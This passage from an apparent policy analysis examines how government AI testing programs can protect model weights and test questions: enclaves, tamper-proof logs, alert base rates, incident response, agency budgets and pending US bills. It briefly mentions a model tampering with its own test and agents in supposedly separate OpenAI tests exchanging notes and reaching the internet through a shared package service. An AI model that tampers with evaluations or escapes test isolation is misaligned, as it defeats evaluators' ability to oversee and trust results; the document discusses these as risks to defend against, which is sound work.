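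The model was also small enough to run on a single Nvidia H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues plan to spread a test across many protected processors next. They consider the slowdown from encryption, under 5 percent, a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review. An agency with only 30 days for a test could settle the contract and review most of the code before the model arrived.

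Enclaves suit question-and-answer tests better than simulated attacks. An agent in a hacking test needs a network to attack, and each connection out of the enclave is another way for the secrets to leak. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might also stop a model that tampered with its own test, because the fingerprint would no longer match. That seems optimistic, since the system takes the fingerprint when the software loads and might not detect changes the model makes later.

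As a less technical alternative, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. The two sides would have to find an organization they both trusted, and anyone who broke into it would have access to both the model and the test.

### What to record

Most insider thefts involve access the person needed for legitimate work, so a testing program also has to record how people use their access. A useful log entry includes the user, the machine, the file or model, the time, and the amount of data moved. The log should also include failed attempts, because someone who tries to open 30 locked folders in an afternoon may be looking for something to steal.

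The people whose actions appear in a log should not be able to change it. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb Akhter deleted government databases and then asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. A program can guard against this by immediately sending each log entry to a separate machine that accepts additions but not edits. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a deletion leaves a visible break. In the 2024 enclave pilot, both organizations could access a shared log of the project's actions, which would make it harder for either to hide what its staff had done.

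A log that contains the full text of every session is itself worth stealing, because it includes the test questions and every successful jailbreak. Staff can encrypt the text, store it separately and open it only during an investigation, while using the times, names and amounts of data for routine monitoring.

### Why most alerts are false

No one can read every log entry, so programs use software that flags unusual activity. When real thieves are rare, most alerts are false alarms, even with good software. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 sessions is malicious, and the software has a 90 percent chance of detecting it but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest sessions. The software will raise about 100 false alarms, and the chance that any given alert is real will be under 1 percent. If each alert takes half an hour to check, staff will spend about 50 hours on them and still have a 10 percent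 chance of missing the thief.

The rates are invented, but they make it possible to compare improvements.

| Change to the basic case | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 1.0% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 90% |
| Only 500 sessions can reach the weights | 5 | 15% | 90% |
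| A second, independent check on every alert | 1 | 45% | 81% |

Even perfect detection hardly changes the odds that an alert points to a thief, because almost all the alerts come from honest people. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more. So does least privilege, because if only 500 sessions can reach the weights, the program has fewer to watch and the thief has to be using one of them.

The second check in the table, which has the same error rates as the first, removes nearly all the false alarms but makes the program more likely to miss the thief. It works this well only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, for example if one looks for unusually large transfers and the other for a login from an unfamiliar machine. Two checks that both react to late-night work would flag the same honest tester twice.

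Since testers' ordinary prompts look suspicious, a decoy file works better than scanning their prompts for signs of misuse. Staff can plant a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, such as a fake set of model weights with a tempting name. Honest people will occasionally open it by mistake, but an alert from the decoy is far more likely to point to real wrongdoing than one about an unusual working pattern.

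### Who reviews the logs

Someone outside the testing team should also review its logs, since a thief may be on the team. The administrators who run the machines have the same conflict of interest and the most power to hide what they did, so a separate security office is a better choice. That office needs someone who understands AI testing. Otherwise, its reviewers may be no better at recognizing a harmful action than Microsoft's escorts were.

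Hurel and colleagues make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for logging and reviewing sessions. That would suit government programs, because the developer will look hardest for signs that someone copied its model, while the agency will care more about protecting its test questions. But an agency that tests models from several companies can't show each of them the whole log. Each developer should see only the entries about its own model, with the text of classified questions removed.

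### What happens after an alert

In the basic case, fewer than one alert in 100 is real, so an alert alone can justify a short pause but not an accusation. If each of the 100 false alarms stopped a session for 10 minutes, testers would lose about 17 hours in total, a reasonable delay for a chance to interrupt the theft of a model. Software can pause the session automatically while a reviewer looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a large export that a manager approved.

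If there is no such explanation, staff should suspend all the person's accounts and cancel any keys that could let them back in. Before wiping or restarting a machine, staff need to save its logs and a copy of its memory, which may be the only evidence of what happened. They can then work out what left the system. A reliable record of outgoing data sets an upper limit on how much was taken over the network. If only 200 megabytes went out, the person did not send an entire one-terabyte model that way.

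The agency then has to notify the developer whose model was at risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts require each side to report breaches. The 72-hour deadline in S. 5601 would apply only to certain defense suppliers, so a testing agreement needs its own deadline. That deadline should bind both sides, because an agency needs to know that its questions leaked from a developer's servers as much as the developer needs to know about a leak of its weights.

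Someone also needs the authority to stop the test. AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of their alert in July, whereas OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. A program can decide in advance that any reviewer may stop a test, but that restarting it requires approval from outside the testing team. The 30-day window will put pressure on these decisions, since each lost day shortens the review.

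Before the test resumes, officials must decide which results they can still use. If someone stole the questions after the model had answered them, the scores remain valid, but the agency needs new questions for the next model. If the suspect could have changed the scoring program, staff should restore a clean copy and regrade the original answers. If the suspect could have changed the model, the agency needs a fresh copy from the developer and must rerun the test.

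## What security measures cost and who should set them

Separate hardware, second approvals and log reviews all cost money, and many also take up days of a review that may last only 30 days. Someone has to decide how much protection is worth the money and time. In the United States, people disagree about which agency should make those decisions, whether the public should see them and whether developers should be free to refuse access.

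### Rules the public can't read

Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House discussed its framework for covered frontier models with companies on August 4, 2026, but had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain also had good reason to ask whether it restricts such sharing.

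Officials had already restricted the American testing center in June, when it was still called CAISI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the executive order. White House officials also had it take down its announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The center kept testing models internally.

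Agencies have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that a detailed public benchmark for hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. A spy who read a full description of the storage arrangements would know which defenses to expect, and a thief could use an assessment of an unreleased model to judge whether it was worth stealing. Even reports on Chinese models carry a risk, because Beijing can learn from them what American testers can detect. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an agency can always release a withheld document later.

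But the administration has not made this argument publicly. Forlini found it unclear whether the administration withheld the framework to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for some other reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

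Five Democratic senators had written to the administration the day before the meeting. They asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk, how they would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. An appeal would do little for a developer that could not see the threshold or the grading. The NSA could let a cleared expert who had no part in the test regrade the model's answers for the developer. This might also reveal tampering with the score.

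Smaller companies have a further complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited by Campus Technology. The White House accepted their request that developers be able to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but a startup that was not there may not know whether the rules cover its model. It would also have less money and fewer staff than those three for a classified review.

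Secrecy can also weaken security. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, partly because outsiders find flaws that the designers missed. This principle applies only partly to a testing program, because details such as guards' schedules would help an intruder even if the locks were good. But rules about who may open a model, when an agency must delete it and how soon it must report a theft don't have to be secret to work. The Energy Department published comparable rules for the Genesis Mission without revealing the data they protect.

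The halt to the center's assessments is harder to defend than the secrecy of the benchmark. Officials linked the halt to carrying out the order, but the framework was finished by August, and the center had not resumed publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Security may not have been the only motive, since people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing.

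The center still issues guidance, including its October practices for handling AI incidents, but general guidance can't replace reports on particular models and tests. AISI described its own July failures in enough detail for other testers to check for the same mistakes. The executive order would not require CAISSI to give a similar account after such an incident.

In their letter, the senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House could reasonably compromise by publishing the framework in the same form, keeping the questions, the threshold and the details of particular buildings in the annex.

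### What $10 million can protect

CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press reports. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Keeping one security analyst on duty day and night takes about five employees, once leave and training are included, so that one post would use an eighth of the budget. RAND's fourth class of attackers, leading state-backed groups, can spend up to $10 million on one operation. A defender doesn't have to match an attacker's spending, but CAISSI's budget also has to cover all its testing and research.

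The center had no permanent director in November. In April, the White House removed one director within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Someone with two jobs can keep routine work going, but will find it harder to refuse a copy of a model that the center can't protect, or to stop a test that a developer and several agencies want to finish.

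Two former officials said the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that politics would influence the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. An informal reporting line is also a security problem, whatever the reason for it, because least privilege depends on clear rules about who may see what. A junior tester may find it hard to refuse a White House aide who asks for a draft.

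A center of this size can probably protect its test questions from criminals, but it probably can't protect a copy of a leading model from a determined foreign state. It can avoid much of that risk by testing models through developers' interfaces instead of holding copies. More money would help, though AISI's larger budget did not prevent its July incident.

OpenAI has asked the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities. The company has a legitimate interest in how well testers protect its models, but it may also prefer a civilian examiner that it already knows. Congress is also considering larger budgets. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft from June 2026 that would give the center a legal basis and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Congress would still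 have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also establish an AI center in law, making it harder for an administration to abolish or rename it.

### Would the NSA be safer?

The NSA already has classified networks, cleared staff and long experience defending secrets against foreign intelligence services. A foreign hacker would probably find it much harder to steal a model from one of the NSA's isolated networks than from a server at a standards agency.

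But it has lost valuable secrets before, and not only through Edward Snowden and Harold Martin. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. The American and British governments say North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals. Losing a covered frontier model could be even worse, because software companies can repair the flaw that a stolen tool exploits, but a stolen model could keep finding new ones.

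The NSA is also less open to outside scrutiny. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this would probably stop if security agencies gained more control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, which he thinks overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA has an inspector general, and the congressional intelligence committees can question its officials, but much of that oversight happens in private, so the public might never learn that the agency had lost a developer's model or graded it wrongly.

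The government could split the work between the NSA and CAISSI. The NSA would run the classified hacking tests and hold any weights the government needs, while CAISSI would test models through developers' interfaces and publish what it safely could. This would fit CAISSI's official role of leading unclassified evaluations. But the center would need an assured place in the process, and the June national security memo left it out of a section on AI threats, according to Hindustan Times.

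### Research centers as outside assessors

The NSA both helps set the standard for covered models and applies it, so the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as an outside check. These centers do long-term research for a government sponsor. The candidates include MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services.

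The centers' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A center might hesitate to tell a major sponsor that its benchmark was badly designed. Even so, the center's specialists could catch errors that the NSA's staff had missed.

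The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers are already equipped for such work. The delay would depend on what the centers assessed. Spending a week on every model would use almost a quarter of the 30-day window. A center could avoid using any of the window by checking the benchmark and the scoring program between models, but it would miss errors that arose only in a particular test.

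Checking the benchmark in advance would also avoid sending the center a copy of the weights. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of a theft each year, as assumed earlier, adding a third site would raise the annual chance of at least one theft from 9.75 to 14.3 percent.

Another proposal is to build testbeds, shared facilities for trying out AI systems. Both the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted AI Act and the draft Great American AI Act include it. FedScoop reports that under the draft, the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation would set up a program for public and private laboratories to evaluate systems together. One well-built testbed could give a small agency or company a better sandbox than it could afford on its own.

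A shared facility also brings outsiders from rival organizations into the same place. At OpenAI, a shared package service let agents in supposedly separate tests exchange notes and reach the internet, and a testbed could fail in a similar way. To prevent this, each organization would need its own accounts and storage, and preferably its own hardware for sensitive models, which would reduce the savings from sharing.

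### Should developers be able to refuse?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that the government can't rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he wrote that after Anthropic announced Mythos, responsible companies showed they would work with the government, but that there is no guarantee this will always be the norm. A developer that had neglected its safeguards would also have the most to lose from a test, and so a strong reason to refuse one.

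The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that the administration doesn't need coercive power because CAISI already tests leading models by agreement before their release. It worries that officials with such power could hold up models to extract political concessions.

The right to refuse also matters for security. A developer that doubts an agency's defenses can offer access through an interface instead of sending the weights, which gives the agency a reason to improve its defenses. A law that removes this choice should impose firm duties on the government in its place.

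Several critics think developers have already lost much of this choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument, citing the loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable and the limits on the release of GPT-5.6. Campus Technology adds that the government can use contracts, research funding and export controls to pressure companies.

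Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without existing statutory authority or a new law. But officials can make a request that a company is afraid to refuse without claiming any such authority. Congress could set clearer limits on both sides. It could build on the order, which has already created a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, this benchmark is the scaffolding for a workable mandatory system.

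The table compares the order with two bills that would make access compulsory.

| | Executive Order 14409 | S. 2938 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, on paper | No | No |
| What the government receives | Access to a covered model for up to 30 days | On request, code, training data, weights and design details | Access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment |
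| Government's security duties | "Appropriate" protections | None specified | None reported |
| If the material leaks | No provision | No provision | None reported |

### S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and supply any material the program needed, which could include a model's weights, code and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. Violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day, so a developer that held back its weights for 30 days over security concerns would owe at least $30 million.

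The duty could begin long before a model was ready for release, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start training a covered system. The department could therefore collect unfinished models and unpublished training methods.

This access would make some tests much better, including searches for backdoors and hidden abilities. But the department could hold material from every major American developer, and a single break-in could expose several companies' secrets.

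The U.S. Senate bill does very little to protect that material. Its opening statement calls for a "secure" testing program, and the program would offer classified testing. The bill does not specify where the department must store the weights, who may access them, how it must vet its staff or when it must delete anything. The program could also arrange classified assessments by third parties, but the bill sets no security requirements for them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill includes no instructions for handling the models the program still held.

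These omissions are striking because hackers had broken into the Energy Department's systems through SharePoint only two months before the senators introduced the bill. The department might well keep the weights on a classified network, which would be much safer than the office systems the hackers reached, but the bill would leave that choice to the department.

S. 2938 could also require material from the wrong models, because it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, regardless of their abilities. According to RAND, better training methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could match a model that was just above the limit in September 2025 with a quarter of the computing power by January 2027. The new model could fall outside the program, while the department went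 on storing larger models that posed less danger. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would not take effect until Congress approved it in a joint resolution.

### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would rely on the NSA instead. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would have to submit a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, MeriTalk reports. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

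New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* says that the NSA would have "full access." If that means a copy of the weights, the government could receive another copy with every substantial update. If an interface is enough, the weights could stay with the developer, though this would put the NSA's test questions at some risk. The regulations could settle this by requiring only as much access as each test needs.

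Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 mentions any requirement that the NSA delete what it receives or tell a developer about a theft. The Commerce Department could add such requirements to the regulations, but it would write the regulations with the NSA, which might resist strict limits on itself.

The bill protects developers against endless delay. If the government failed to finish the review by the deadline, which would be 60 days at most with the extension, the developer could release the model anyway. This could create a problem after a security incident. If the NSA suspected on day 40 that someone had altered the scores and needed three weeks to investigate, the deadline would pass before it could finish, and the developer could release a model that nobody had reliably tested. Pausing the deadline for serious incidents would prevent this, provided that an outside official had to approve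 the pause and it had a fixed limit.

### Who pays for a leak?

Existing law would give limited help to a developer whose model was leaked or stolen from the government. A federal official who discloses a trade secret without authorization can go to prison, but a prosecution doesn't restore the secret. If a foreign hacker stole the model, there might be no official to prosecute.

The developer might seek compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company money for disclosing trade secrets submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not for disclosing data submitted without that promise. S. 2938 contains no such promise, and a theft by hackers would be hard to treat as a disclosure by the government. A developer that had to hand over its weights might therefore bear most of the loss itself.

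Congress could fix much of this with a short law that guarantees confidentiality, requires agencies to delete their copies after each test and sets a deadline for telling the developer about a suspected theft. S. 5601 would give defense suppliers 72 hours to report acute risks, and the same deadline could apply to agencies. Compensation is harder, because the loss of a leading model could cost billions of dollars and it would be hard to prove which copy had leaked. But even limited liability would give agencies a reason not to ask for weights they don't need.

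### Proposals that rely on private evaluators

Private evaluators could do some of the testing instead. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, provides for licensed "independent verification organizations." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," and says Anthropic plans to give them desks, badges and laptops. Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5.

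Evaluators who work inside a company don't need to take a copy of the model away, but they gain the kind of access that Linwei Ding abused at Google. The company therefore has to vet and monitor them as it would its own engineers. It can also restrict what they see or end the arrangement, which makes them a weaker check than an agency with legal powers.

Congress may soon give agencies more of those powers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting, among other changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the new reporting duties apply only to companies, an American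 agency whose test went wrong as AISI's did could still keep the incident to itself.
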